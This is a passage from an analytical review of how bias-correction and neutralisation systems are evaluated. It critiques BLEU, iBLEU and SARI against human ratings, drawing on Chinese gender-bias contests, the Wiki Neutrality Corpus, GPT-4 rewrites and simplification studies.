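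Imitation can't fully explain the result, though. Ordinary fine-tuning, the most direct way to imitate the annotators, reached only 0.248 and scored below GPT-4o. Preference training added 0.038, and part of that gain may come from better corrections. Cheng and colleagues could have separated the effect of better corrections from that of imitation by also training a model to prefer the annotators' corrections over equally good ones by GPT-4. Any rise in the score would then come from wording alone. They could also have asked people to rate the outputs.

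### Do low scores mean that correction is still hard?

Li and colleagues call performance on correction "consistently low" and conclude that mitigating gender bias in Chinese remains a challenge. The best score falls from 0.850 for detection to 0.646 for classification and 0.294 for correction, which they take as support for ordering the tasks by difficulty.

These scores aren't on the same scale. The first two are F1 scores for labels, and the third is an average of overlap metrics. If half the test sentences are biased, a program that labels every sentence as biased gets an F1 of 0.67 for detection. The free rewrite "The lyrics are about how people imagine hell" would get a three-metric mean of 0.48, even though it is unbiased and fluent. If BLEU is close to zero for technical reasons, as it may have been in the contest, a system that did very well on the other two metrics could hardly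 exceed a mean of 0.67.

The leaderboard also lacks a baseline that copies the input unchanged. A few published CORGI-PM examples suggest that such a system could conceivably have won. If BLEU is always zero and the other two metrics count characters, a copy of the sentence about the cleaning woman gets a mean score of 0.60. In the other two examples the reference adds a comment, but copies still get 0.42 for the line about the world that belonged to the men and 0.33 for the sentence about the home front. All three scores beat the winner's 0.294, though the examples are short and may not be typical.

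MAP-Neo, which scored 0.091, is a poor substitute for this baseline. Li and colleagues don't explain how they ran it, and such a low score suggests that its outputs share very little with the references. A system could beat it and still do no better than leaving the sentences unchanged.

The 2023 results give another reason for caution. By the contest's formula, all four GPT-3 models would outscore the 2025 winner, with means of 0.62 for Davinci, 0.43 for Curie and Babbage, and 0.32 for the small Ada. This doesn't prove that the older models were better, because the test sentences were different and the scoring programs may have been too. But raters saw little bias in the output of any of the four, so a mean of 0.3 or 0.4 is compatible with low bias ratings.

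Li and colleagues may be right that correction is hard, because outputs that overlap so little with the references could be clumsy, unfaithful or still biased. But without human ratings of the entries, the low scores show only that the systems worded their sentences differently from the annotators.

The three-metric mean doesn't seem to have been widely adopted. PolEval, the Polish proofreading contest of the same year, ranked systems by the F1 of the changed words and treated BLEU as secondary. *UnBias-Plus* used a language model to rate the rewrites in addition to measuring overlap, and one system with a ROUGE-L of 0.72 got only 3.08 out of 5.

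The LT-EDI 2026 contest replaced overlap with scoring by a language model and spot checks by human experts, but this method has its own difficulties. The system by Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan came third of nine in English rewriting with exactly 80.0000% on each of the contest's three criteria. The identical scores could be a coincidence, or the scoring may not have really separated the criteria.

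## Neutralising Wikipedia sentences

Unlike the two Chinese evaluations, the English study by Pryzant and colleagues reports a score for unchanged copies, along with human ratings. They built the Wiki Neutrality Corpus from 423,823 Wikipedia revisions made between 2004 and 2019 in which the editor cited the "neutral point of view" (NPOV) policy. After filtering, they had about 180,000 pairs of biased and neutralised sentences.

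The filtering favours copying the original sentence. Pryzant and colleagues matched each old sentence with the new sentence that had the highest BLEU against it, and discarded revisions that changed more than half of the words. They experimented only on the 55,503 pairs in which the editor changed or deleted a single word, and kept 1,000 of these for testing.

Most of the edits have nothing to do with gender. Pryzant and colleagues labelled 500 pairs from the full corpus by hand. Framing accounted for 57.7% of them, as when an editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on". Another 25.0% involved wording that makes a claim sound more or less credible, such as "exposed". Only 11.7% concerned demographic bias, which covers race and other groups as well as gender, and the remaining 5.6% were noise. The results may therefore not carry over fully to gender bias, because an editor can often delete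 a slanted adverb but has to replace "his". One simple system, which deleted the word it scored as most biased, reproduced the editor's sentence 38% of the time, so at least 38% of the test edits were pure deletions.

For the human ratings, Pryzant and colleagues gave about 30,000 crowdworkers a test on recognising biased statements, and roughly half passed. Those who passed compared outputs with their sources, without knowing which was which. They rated the difference in fluency and in bias from −2 to 2, and the change in meaning from 0 ("identical") to 4 ("totally different"). An unedited copy of the source would get 0 on all three scales, so these ratings have the baseline that the Chinese ratings lack.

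Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.65 for fluency, 0.51 for bias and 0.33 for meaning.

### Systems that score below a copy

Pryzant and colleagues built two systems, MODULAR and CONCURRENT. In MODULAR, a detector first estimates the probability pᵢ that word i is biased. The editing network represents each word as a vector hᵢ, and the system adds pᵢ · v to it, where v is a vector learned in training. The words rated most likely to be biased therefore carry the strongest signal for change. CONCURRENT uses Google's language model BERT to encode the source sentence and rewrites it directly, without a separate detector.

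They compared these with four earlier systems. Delete Retrieve and Back Translation come from research on style transfer, which changes a text's style but keeps its content. Transformer and Seq2Seq are translation models, trained here to turn biased sentences into neutral ones. Two simple detectors delete or replace a single word. In the table, lower numbers are better for bias and change in meaning. The second column is explained below.

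| Output | BLEU | Share of gap above copying | Exact matches | Fluency | Bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source copied | 91.33 | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Detector, deletes a word | 92.43 | 13% | 38.2% | −0.253 | −0.324 | 1.108 |
| Detector, replaces a word | 92.51 | 14% | 36.6% | −0.233 | −0.327 | 1.139 |
| Delete Retrieve | 88.46 | −33% | 14.5% | −0.209 | −0.456 | 1.294 |
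| Back Translation | 84.95 | −74% | 9.9% | −0.359 | −0.390 | 1.126 |
| Transformer | 86.40 | −57% | 24.3% | −0.259 | −0.458 | 0.905 |
| Seq2Seq | 89.03 | −27% | 23.9% | −0.423 | −0.436 | 1.294 |
| MODULAR | 93.52 | 25% | 45.8% | −0.078 | −0.467 | 0.996 |
| CONCURRENT | 93.94 | 30% | 44.9% | 0.132 | −0.423 | 0.758 |
| Editor's version | 100.0 | 100% | 100% | −0.077 | −0.551 | 1.128 |

Copying the source gets a BLEU of 91.33 but never matches the editor's sentence. All four earlier systems score lower, between 84.95 and 89.03, so by BLEU alone they seem worse than leaving the text unchanged. Yet the raters found that each of the four reduced bias by a statistically significant amount, between 0.39 and 0.46 points. The editors' own changes reduced it by only 0.55.

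By contrast, the two detectors both scored higher than copying on BLEU but reduced bias the least of all the systems, by about 0.33 points. They change at most one word, so their BLEU falls little even when they pick the wrong word.

Seq2Seq matches the editor exactly in 24% of the sentences but scores below a system that never does, because of its output on the other 76%. BLEU is roughly a plain average over sentences here, so if the exact matches score 100 each, the rest must average about 86 to give a total of 89. In those sentences, Seq2Seq must have changed words that the editor left alone. Some of these changes damaged the text, since Seq2Seq had the worst fluency of all the systems, but harmless rewording would have lowered its BLEU score just as much.

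### BLEU as a share of the gap

All the BLEU scores in the table lie between 84 and 100, so the differences look small. One remedy is to express each score as a share of the distance between copying and a perfect score:

share = (BLEU − 91.33) / (100 − 91.33)

MODULAR then gets 25%, CONCURRENT 30% and Seq2Seq −27%.

As with gender-neutral rewriting, a BLEU score that looks nearly perfect can still leave much of the gap between the score for copying the input unchanged and a perfect score. Rescaled scores are also easier to compare between test sets where copying gets different scores, such as one with long sentences and one with short ones.

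Rescaling can't change the order of the systems, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides the results by another. CONCURRENT is still far ahead of Transformer, at 30% against −57%, although the raters saw slightly more bias reduction from Transformer. The rescaled scores still don't distinguish copying from valid alternatives to the editor's wording.

Pryzant and colleagues' error analysis suggests that valid alternatives to the editor's sentence are common. They examined 50 outputs that did not match the editor's version. In 38% of these the model had left the biased wording in place, 12% were disfluent and 8% came from faulty pairs in the corpus. The remaining 42% contained a different edit from the editor's, and 80% of those edits were valid neutralisations. Most of the outputs for faulty pairs were also valid, so about 41% of all the outputs counted as errors were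 valid neutralisations.

If the same share holds for MODULAR, which failed to match the editor in 54% of the test sentences, about 22% of its outputs were good corrections that counted as failures. Its success rate would be around 68% instead of 46%. This estimate is based on only 50 errors and could easily be off by several points, but the correction is large enough to matter.

### What the correlations were

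Pryzant and colleagues also report that BLEU's correlation with the human ratings is 0.65 for fluency, 0.34 for bias and 0.16 for meaning. For the share of exact matches, the correlations are 0.56, 0.52 and 0.20. They conclude that BLEU is more closely related to fluency, that exact matching is more closely related to bias reduction, and that neither can replace human judgment.

The label on these figures, "Spearman correlation (R²)", is unclear, because R² is normally the square of a correlation. If 0.34 is the squared value, the correlation between BLEU and bias reduction is 0.58, which is respectable. If 0.34 is the correlation itself, BLEU accounts for only about 12% of the variation in bias ratings.

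The published figures appear to be plain Pearson correlations between average scores, based on eight systems and the editor's version, so neither reading seems to be right. Calculating Pearson's correlation over the nine rated rows of the table above gives exactly 0.65, 0.34 and 0.16 for BLEU, and comes within about 0.01 of the published figures for exact matches.

The editor's version doesn't belong in this calculation. It is the reference, so its BLEU is 100 by definition, and the raters also gave it the best bias score. Without it, the correlation with bias reduction turns negative, falling from 0.34 to −0.24 for BLEU and from 0.52 to −0.16 for exact matches. BLEU's correlation with fluency barely changes, from 0.65 to 0.68.

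The negative value is weak evidence, because the sign of the correlation depends on which systems are included, as it does with the four GPT-3 models. Leaving out the two detectors as well gives a correlation of 0.36 over the remaining six systems. The table supports a link between BLEU and fluency, but provides no dependable evidence of one between BLEU and bias reduction.

A low score for change in meaning is good only if the bias has gone, because an unchanged copy of the sentence would get a perfect 0. Raters judged that the editors' changes altered the meaning more (1.128) than CONCURRENT's did (0.758). But an editor who replaces "exposed" with "described" intends to change what the sentence implies. Some raters may have counted this as a change in meaning and others not, which could explain why they agreed so little.

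### Text from outside Wikipedia

CONCURRENT has the higher BLEU score of the two new systems. Pryzant and colleagues then tried both on partisan books, news headlines and speeches by Donald Trump. No editor had written reference versions of these texts, so only human ratings were possible. They recruited 1,800 raters for 200 sentences.

| Text | MODULAR, bias | CONCURRENT, bias |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan books | −0.509 | −0.184 |
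| News headlines | −0.511 | −0.393 |
| Trump speeches | −0.563 | −0.127 |

MODULAR reduced bias about as much as it had on Wikipedia. CONCURRENT reduced it much less, and its reductions for books and speeches weren't significantly different from zero. In "This includes amazing Americans like", MODULAR deleted "amazing", while CONCURRENT replaced it with "some". CONCURRENT preserved fluency and meaning better on all three kinds of text, as expected from a system that changes less. Choosing it for its BLEU score would therefore have produced more fluent sentences but left more of the original bias.

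### GPT-4 changes more than the editors did

The systems in the table were small models trained only on this task. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the task to a general-purpose model, an early 2024 version of GPT-4. They tried four prompts on 200 biased passages from the corpus, no longer limited to single-word edits. Two prompts asked for a neutral version directly. The other two used "constitutional AI", in which the model critiques the passage against the policy and then revises it. One prompt of each kind also told the model to change as few words as possible.

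Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the words that GPT-4 removed with those the editor had removed, leaving out common function words. On average across the prompts, GPT-4 made 79% of the editor's deletions (recall), but only 37% of GPT-4's deletions were ones the editor had also made (precision).

It also added a great deal. Editors removed 2.4 words on average and added 1.4. GPT-4 removed 5.8 and added 8.0.

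| Prompt | Recall | Precision | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique first | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Critique first, few changes | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Direct | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Direct, few changes | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The four prompts rank in exactly the opposite order by BLEU and by recall. The prompt that removed the most of the wording editors objected to has by far the lowest BLEU, while the most restrained prompt, which left a third of that wording in, has the highest. Recall is also an incomplete measure of success, since a system that deleted every word would have a recall of 1.

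Ashkinaze and colleagues don't give a BLEU score for copying the original sentence unchanged. Sentences in the full corpus average 28 words, and editors revised an average of about four words in each. If the editor replaced four adjacent words in the middle of such a sentence, a copy of the original would score 0.79. If the four words were too far apart for any n-gram to contain two of them, the copy would score 0.58. The first three prompts therefore probably scored lower than copying would have, and the fourth may have too.

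Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) later separated restraint from neutrality more clearly in *WETBench*. They extended the corpus to Portuguese and Vietnamese and had GPT-4o mini neutralise sentences with different prompts. They measured each output's overlap with the editor's version and trained a classifier to label outputs as biased or neutral.

| Prompt, English sentences | BLEU | Classified as neutral |
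|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 0.35 | 90% |
| Instruction with the policy explained | 0.36 | 94% |
| Policy and one example | 0.52 | 91% |
| Policy and five examples | 0.55 | 91% |

Giving the model five examples of real edits raised BLEU from 0.35 to 0.55 but left the share of neutral outputs almost unchanged. Quaremba and colleagues attribute the gain to the model imitating how little editors change, since editors delete only 14% of the words on average and add 7%. The prompt with the highest share of neutral outputs had nearly the lowest BLEU.

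Portuguese doesn't follow this pattern. BLEU rose from 0.41 to 0.55, and the neutral share also rose, from 86% to 91%. The Vietnamese classifier was barely better than chance, so its figures mean little. The classifier was equally weak for whole English paragraphs, and the published overlap scores for these are identical to those for single sentences, probably because of a copying error.

*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of this work, repeats the English result as a gain of 0.21 in BLEU and 0.01 in classifier accuracy. It concludes from its comparison of prompts, which also covers summaries and new paragraphs, that detailed prompts produce higher-quality text. For neutralisation, the scores mainly show that the text is closer to what an editor would have written. That was a sensible goal for a project that needed machine-written text resembling human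 edits, but it isn't evidence of less bias.

### Did readers prefer better neutrality?

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 147 crowdworkers in the United States which version they preferred. After three practice questions with feedback, each worker saw ten biased passages, each with one revision by the Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4. The changes were marked, but the workers were not told who wrote which revision. The GPT-4 revisions came only from the two prompts with instructions to make few changes.

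The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version over the editor's as more neutral in about 70% of cases and as more fluent in 61%. BLEU ranks the editor's version higher because it is the reference and so scores a perfect 1. The preferred GPT-4 outputs came from prompts with average BLEU scores of 0.44 and 0.64. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it also treats the editor's version as 100%.

The crowdworkers' choices were not necessarily judgements of neutrality. They may have had to choose between versions they considered equal, so Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a small follow-up in which 20 people could also answer that there was no real difference. These people did so in 21% of cases and still chose GPT-4 far more often than the editor.

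The results suggest that people didn't take a larger number of marked changes as a sign of a more thorough job. With the critique, GPT-4 changed about 13 words per passage, compared with 6 for the direct prompt and 4 for the editors, yet the two prompts won almost equally often on neutrality (69% and 70%). Better style doesn't seem to fully explain the neutrality ratings either, since the critique prompt had a smaller advantage in fluency than the direct prompt (57%, compared with 65%) but almost the same advantage in neutrality.

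Careless answers could also explain the preference for GPT-4, since the median participant got only two of the three practice questions right. But the preference rose to 75% among those who got all three right. So the crowdworkers probably did see GPT-4's versions as more neutral, though it is harder to say whether they were right.

Pryzant and colleagues give some reason to doubt human ratings of remaining bias. They showed people biased sentences and asked them to find the word that the editor had changed. People found it 54% of the time, and the best detector found it 76% of the time. In an earlier experiment that they cite, untrained workers scored only 37%. Even 54% is far above the roughly 4% expected by chance in a sentence of 26 words, and some of the wrong answers may have been words that also deserved changing. Comparing two marked revisions is also easier than searching a sentence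 unaided. Still, people who often can't find what an editor objected to may not notice when a revision fails to fix it.

The passages that Ashkinaze and colleagues examined themselves include both good and bad edits by GPT-4. One biased sentence said that a clinic for herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". GPT-4 seems to have followed the policy better than the editor in this case. In another passage, GPT-4 replaced the biased phrase "noted photographer" with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is no more neutral.

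GPT-4 also tended to hedge. Two of the researchers checked 48 of its revisions and found unnecessary additions in 14, most often caveats or a second side to the story, but no invented facts. Wikipedia's policy forbids presenting facts as opinions. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." Ordinary readers may well see such a caveat as a mark of neutrality. This would produce the disagreement in question, with readers preferring sentences that an editor would reject.

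In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), editors complained that language models' output often breaks Wikipedia's core policies, and neutrality was among their most frequent concerns. However, they were discussing machine-written text in general, not corrections of single sentences, and they knew that a machine had written it.

The editor's version is also an imperfect standard, because each reference in the corpus is one editor's decision on one occasion. Pryzant and colleagues found that people with less than a month of experience made 15% of the neutralising edits, compared with 34% of other edits. Experienced editors therefore made most of the neutralising edits, but the study counted anyone with more than a month of experience as experienced.

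A single sentence may also give too little context to judge bias. As Johnson and colleagues explain, NPOV covers both tone and "due weight", which means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Calling someone a dictator may be slanted in one article and an accurate summary of the sources in another. An editor who knew the article could have had good reasons for a choice that looks timid to a crowdworker, but nobody can infer them from the sentence pair.

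The 70% is therefore good evidence that the public finds GPT-4's versions more neutral, but weak evidence that they comply better with the policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and say that Wikipedia editors would be the ideal judges, though hard to recruit. Until a panel of editors rates the same passages blind, either explanation could be right, and each may hold for different sentences.

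If the crowdworkers are right, BLEU penalises the better corrections. If the editors are right, BLEU is somewhat useful, because it lowers the score of a system that rewrites more than necessary, and volunteers have to check every unnecessary change. But precision measures unnecessary rewriting more directly, and it doesn't give a copied sentence a high score.

### Using editors' complaints instead of their wording

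Rewrites can also be judged against editors' views of what was wrong, without having to match the editors' wording. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) collected 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss possible breaches of neutrality, each with an editor's description of the problem. A language model judged whether a rewrite had fixed that problem and scored it from 1 to 5 on how fully it resolved the problem, how well it preserved the facts, and its tone and fluency.

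| System | Problem fixed | Preservation | Fluency | Average of the four marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no rules | 6.5% | 4.94 | 5.00 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3, all policy rules | 62.6% | 3.99 | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Qwen3, only the rules that apply | 64.5% | 3.70 | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4, no rules | 32.7% | 4.70 | 4.58 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4, only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 4.13 | 4.21 | 3.96 |

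Without the policy's rules, Qwen3 fixed the problem in only 6.5% of the sentences but got almost perfect marks for preservation and fluency, probably because it changed very little. The average of the four marks barely reflects this failure. With the relevant rules, Qwen3 fixed ten times as many sentences, but its average rose by just 0.13.

To guard against copying, Sun and colleagues also count any rewrite whose characters are more than 98% identical to the source as a failure, regardless of the judge's verdict. The rule takes little computation and needs no reference, but it could reject a valid correction in a long passage. For example, deleting "noted" and the space after it from a 400-character passage removes only 1.5% of the text.

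## Correlation studies in simplification and style transfer

Few studies of bias correction have collected enough human ratings to test a metric properly. Researchers have collected more for text simplification, which makes a sentence easier to read, and for style transfer, which changes a style such as politeness, sentiment or toxicity. Both tasks, like bias correction, require changing one property of the source text and keeping the rest.

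Simplification and style transfer can differ from debiasing in ways that weaken the comparison. Difficulty is usually spread over a whole sentence, while bias may be in a single word, so a system that changes very little can remove all the bias but will rarely simplify much. Leaving a sentence unchanged can also be correct in simplification, if the sentence is already simple enough, but leaving a biased sentence unchanged is always a failure. Sentiment transfer changes meaning more than most bias correction does, because turning a complaint into praise reverses what the writer claimed. Detoxification, which removes insults and obscenities but keeps the message, is probably the closest match to debiasing.

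### BLEU and simplicity

For *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018) asked four annotators to split 359 Wikipedia sentences into shorter ones. For example, "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" became "He settled in London. He devoted himself chiefly to practical teaching." Three native speakers then rated the first 70 sentences and the outputs of simplification systems for grammar, meaning preservation and simplicity.

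With eight references per sentence, the unchanged source got a BLEU of 94.63 and the human splits got 73.03. The raters saw a much smaller difference. On scales from 1 to 5, grammar fell from 4.80 for the source to 4.43 for the splits, and meaning preservation fell from 5.00 to 4.70. In the Wikipedia neutrality data, an unchanged copy of the source got a BLEU of 91.33 with only one reference.

The references probably explain much of the copy's score. They come from TurkCorpus, for which Wei Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to replace difficult words without splitting sentences or deleting content. About 16% of these references are identical to the source, and a copy matches every n-gram if just one of its eight references is identical.

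Sulem and colleagues also calculated rank correlations over seven systems that don't split sentences. BLEU's correlation with rated simplicity was −0.59 with eight references and −0.81 with one. Its correlation with how few edits separated the output from the source was 0.82 and 0.86, respectively. BLEU therefore mostly measured how little a system had changed the source, and systems that changed less tended to produce less simple sentences.

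Seven systems is a small sample, and they aren't independent, since one is the unchanged source and four are variants of the same neural model. The published p-value of 0.08 for the correlation of −0.59 also appears to be one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.16. The result with one reference is stronger.

BLEU correlated better with meaning preservation, reaching 0.89 over the same seven systems with eight references, but closeness to the source, which needs no references, reached 0.86. When Sulem and colleagues added the human splits to the comparison, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.13, while that of closeness fell only to 0.51.

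### Varied references and a positive correlation

In *ASSET*, Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues (2020) found a more favourable result for BLEU. They collected ten new simplifications of each TurkCorpus sentence from crowdworkers, who were free to split, paraphrase and delete. Only 0.4% of the new references are identical to the source. They then chose one system output for each of 100 sentences and collected 15 ratings per output on each criterion.

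With the new references, BLEU's correlation was 0.61 with meaning preservation, 0.42 with fluency and 0.31 with simplicity. With the TurkCorpus references, its correlation with simplicity was 0.18 and not statistically significant. More varied references seem to help, although the difference is modest for a sample of 100.

The positive correlation may be consistent with Sulem and colleagues' findings. They compared averages for whole systems, whereas Alva-Manchego and colleagues compared single outputs, some of which may have been garbled. Garbled text would score badly on both BLEU and simplicity, much as the weakest Czech translation system did on BLEU and gender.

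Later figures support this explanation. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) analysed a larger release of the ASSET ratings and found that simplicity correlated at 0.71 with meaning preservation and 0.83 with fluency. If the 0.71 correlation also holds for the original 100 outputs, BLEU's correlation with simplicity among outputs that preserve meaning equally well would be about −0.2. The estimate is rough because the two sets of ratings aren't identical, but it suggests that BLEU scores reflected a sentence's general quality rather than its simplicity.

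Even for meaning preservation, BLEU correlated slightly less strongly with the ASSET ratings (0.61) than the edit distance between source and output did (−0.67).

### iBLEU

One remedy is to subtract credit for similarity to the source. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed iBLEU, in which c is the output, r the reference and s the source:

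iBLEU = α · BLEU(c, r) − (1 − α) · BLEU(c, s)

A smaller α penalizes copying more. With α = 0.5, the score is half the difference between BLEU against the reference and BLEU against the biased source. The tests with two references suggested the same subtraction.

With α = 0.8, the copy of the sentence about mankind's perceived idea of hell scores 0.8 · 0.70 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.36. The output with "people" has a BLEU of 0.70 against both the source and the reference, so it scores 0.42 and ranks above the copy. The free rewrite about how people imagine hell scores only 0.17, and would score higher than the copy only if α were below about 0.63.

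Such a low α can be risky if developers also tune systems on the metric. Sun and Zhou did this for paraphrasing and found that outputs became "completely incomprehensible" when α fell below 0.6. Lowering α from 1 to 0.7 reduced copying. Of 200 human labels for variety, those meaning "almost same" as the source fell from 62 to 9, but those meaning the output was unusable rose from 16 to 35.

In the simplification study by Sulem and colleagues, iBLEU with eight references had exactly the same correlations with the human ratings as BLEU, probably because its penalty for overlap with the source was too small to change the order of the systems. With α = 0.9, for example, the unchanged source would score 0.9 · 94.63 − 10, or 75.2. The human splits would score at most 0.9 · 73.03, or 65.7, even if they shared nothing with the source.

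### SARI

SARI, which Wei Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016 for simplification, uses the source differently. It scores three kinds of editing decision:

- Add: of the n-grams that the output adds to the source, how many are in the reference, and how many of the reference's additions does the output include?
- Keep: of the source n-grams that the output keeps, how many does the reference also keep, and how many of those kept by the reference does the output keep?
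- Delete: of the source n-grams that the output drops, how many does the reference also drop, and how many of the reference's deletions does the output make?

Each pair of questions gives a precision and a recall, which combine into an F1 score. The final score is the mean of the three F1 scores, each averaged over n-grams of one to four words.

Counting only single words, the copy of the sentence about hell keeps 11 words, 10 of them correctly, so its keep score is 0.95. Its add and delete scores are 0 because the editor added "humanity" and deleted "mankind", while the copy changes nothing. The mean of the three scores is 0.32. The other output keeps the correct ten words and correctly deletes "mankind", but it adds "people" instead of "humanity", so its mean is 0.67. The table gives the full scores, which use n-grams of all four lengths.

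| Output | BLEU | iBLEU, α = 0.8 | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source unchanged ("mankind's") | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| "People's" | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| "Men's" | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| "The lyrics are about 's perceived idea of hell." | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| "The lyrics are about how people imagine hell." | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Identical to the reference ("humanity's") | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

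SARI is the only one of the three metrics that ranks both unbiased alternatives above the copy. Regardless of sentence length, a copy scores at most a third of the maximum, while an output that replaces the one biased word with a neutral word other than the reference's scores two thirds.

But SARI gives "men's" the same score as "people's", because it only checks whether "mankind" is gone and whether the new word matches the editor's. It also gives that score to the ungrammatical sentence that drops "mankind" without replacing it. Detoxification has a similar problem. *AMEND* (2026) points out that a system that just masks offensive words can remove all the toxicity but make the text less fluent.

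SARI scores would also be misleading where a CORGI-PM annotator added a comment but left the biased sentence intact. The reference then contains every biased word, so a system that deletes one scores lower.

SARI scores also depend on which version of the program computes them. Some versions use only precision for deletions, and a copy deletes nothing, so its deletion precision is 0/0. If the program counts this as 1, the copy's SARI rises from 0.28 to 0.61, while the free rewrite gets 0.32 in that version. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that Hugging Face's version gives significantly different scores from the original for some passages. The organisers used the original because, to their knowledge, it was the only version shown to correlate with human ratings.

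### How SARI compares with human ratings

*Sentence Simplification with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Vu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *A New Dataset and Empirical Study for Sentence Simplification in Chinese* (2023) also report correlations for both BLEU and SARI. The rows below aren't strictly comparable, because the studies differ in whether they correlated ranks or scores and whether they compared systems or single sentences.

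| Ratings | BLEU, meaning | BLEU, simplicity | SARI, meaning | SARI, simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulem and colleagues, no splits | 0.89 | −0.59 | −0.86 | 0.52 |
| Sulem and colleagues, with human splits | 0.13 | −0.42 | −0.72 | 0.26 |
| Vu and colleagues | 0.90 | −0.56 | −0.81 | 0.73 |
| Alva-Manchego and colleagues, new references | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Alva-Manchego and colleagues, TurkCorpus references | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
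| Chinese sentences, counted by word | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

SARI correlates better with simplicity than BLEU does in most rows, but its correlation with meaning is strongly negative in the first three. Systems seem to score higher on BLEU when they leave the text alone and higher on SARI when they change it. For the Chinese sentences, counting characters instead of words raised SARI's correlation with simplicity from 0.41 to 0.46.

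Vu and colleagues also tuned the same neural model once for BLEU and once for SARI, and three volunteers rated the outputs from 1 to 5. On sentences from the TurkCorpus test set, the BLEU version scored 1.94 for simplicity and 4.58 for meaning, while the SARI version scored 2.90 and 3.95. A smaller Wikipedia test set showed the same pattern. On news articles, however, the BLEU version scored higher on both simplicity (3.39 against 3.01) and meaning (3.13 against 2.78).

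They warn that SARI can be very high for ungrammatical output that differs greatly from the source. So when tuning for SARI, they rejected any version of the model whose BLEU fell below a set minimum. This is a sensible use of BLEU, as a check for badly garbled text rather than a measure of success.

*LENS* (2022) tested this weakness directly by comparing unchanged copies of sentences with versions that had 10% of the words dropped, 5% of them scrambled or a full stop inserted in the middle. SARI ranked the damaged versions above the copies, while BERTScore ranked some of the copied or damaged texts above human simplifications. LENS, a metric trained on human ratings of simplifications, ranked the human versions first and the copies above the damaged versions. Training a comparable metric for bias correction would first require collecting enough human ratings.

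Removing bad sentences from the sample can make the correlations between metrics and human ratings disappear. *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) collected ratings of human-written simplifications, nearly all of which should be fluent. Neither BLEU nor SARI correlated significantly with any of the rated qualities. The same may happen when comparing bias correction systems that all produce fluent text.

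SARI may still suit bias correction better than these results suggest. Alva-Manchego and colleagues point out that it did well in its original test, where raters found the altered words and counted how many were good replacements. Someone rating bias would do much the same for most CORGI-PM corrections and for the single-word Wikipedia edits, but none of these studies asked anyone to rate bias.

### What style transfer metrics measure

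Style transfer researchers often have no references, so many compare the output with the source and treat the score as a measure of meaning preservation. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, object that this penalises a system for changing the words it was supposed to change. They proposed replacing style words with a placeholder before comparing the sentences. If "mankind" and "people" are masked, the two sentences about hell become identical, as they should for a measure that ignores bias. Masking also raised agreement between human raters of content from 0.17 to 0.30 (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, it requires a list of words to mask, and bias often lies in a whole claim rather than in particular words.

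Pauli and colleagues tested eight metrics on ratings from earlier studies of sentiment, formality, simplification, medical language and inappropriate arguments. They suspected that these ratings made overlap metrics seem more accurate than they were, because failed outputs also happened to look unlike their sources. They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites, two for each source. One changed the style a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed close to the source's wording but contained a factual error.

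For instance, one task was to make the sentence "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. In the first rewrite, the two presidents strengthen "important ties over lunch". In the second, the Chinese president enjoys lunches with "the Brazilian first lady". The second rewrite shares more of the source's wording but names the wrong guest.

The table shows correlations with human ratings of content preservation. All the metrics compare the output with the source, and the first three columns are averages or totals over several tasks.

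| Metric | Outputs of real systems | Rewrites by people | New test set | Detoxification in the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, prompted to rate | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the outputs of real systems, BLEU does reasonably well and the learned metrics match or beat the language model. On the new test set, BLEU's correlation is negative and only the language model does well. (The main text gives this model 70 billion parameters, but the appendix names a version with 8 billion.)

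The negative correlations largely result from the design, since Pauli and colleagues deliberately paired faithful content with new wording and false content with old wording. The correlations still show that BLEU's 0.57 depends on the kind of outputs in the sample, though not how often real systems produce such pairs. A bias correction system that rewrites freely, as GPT-4 did with Wikipedia sentences, may produce more of the outputs that BLEU scores wrongly.

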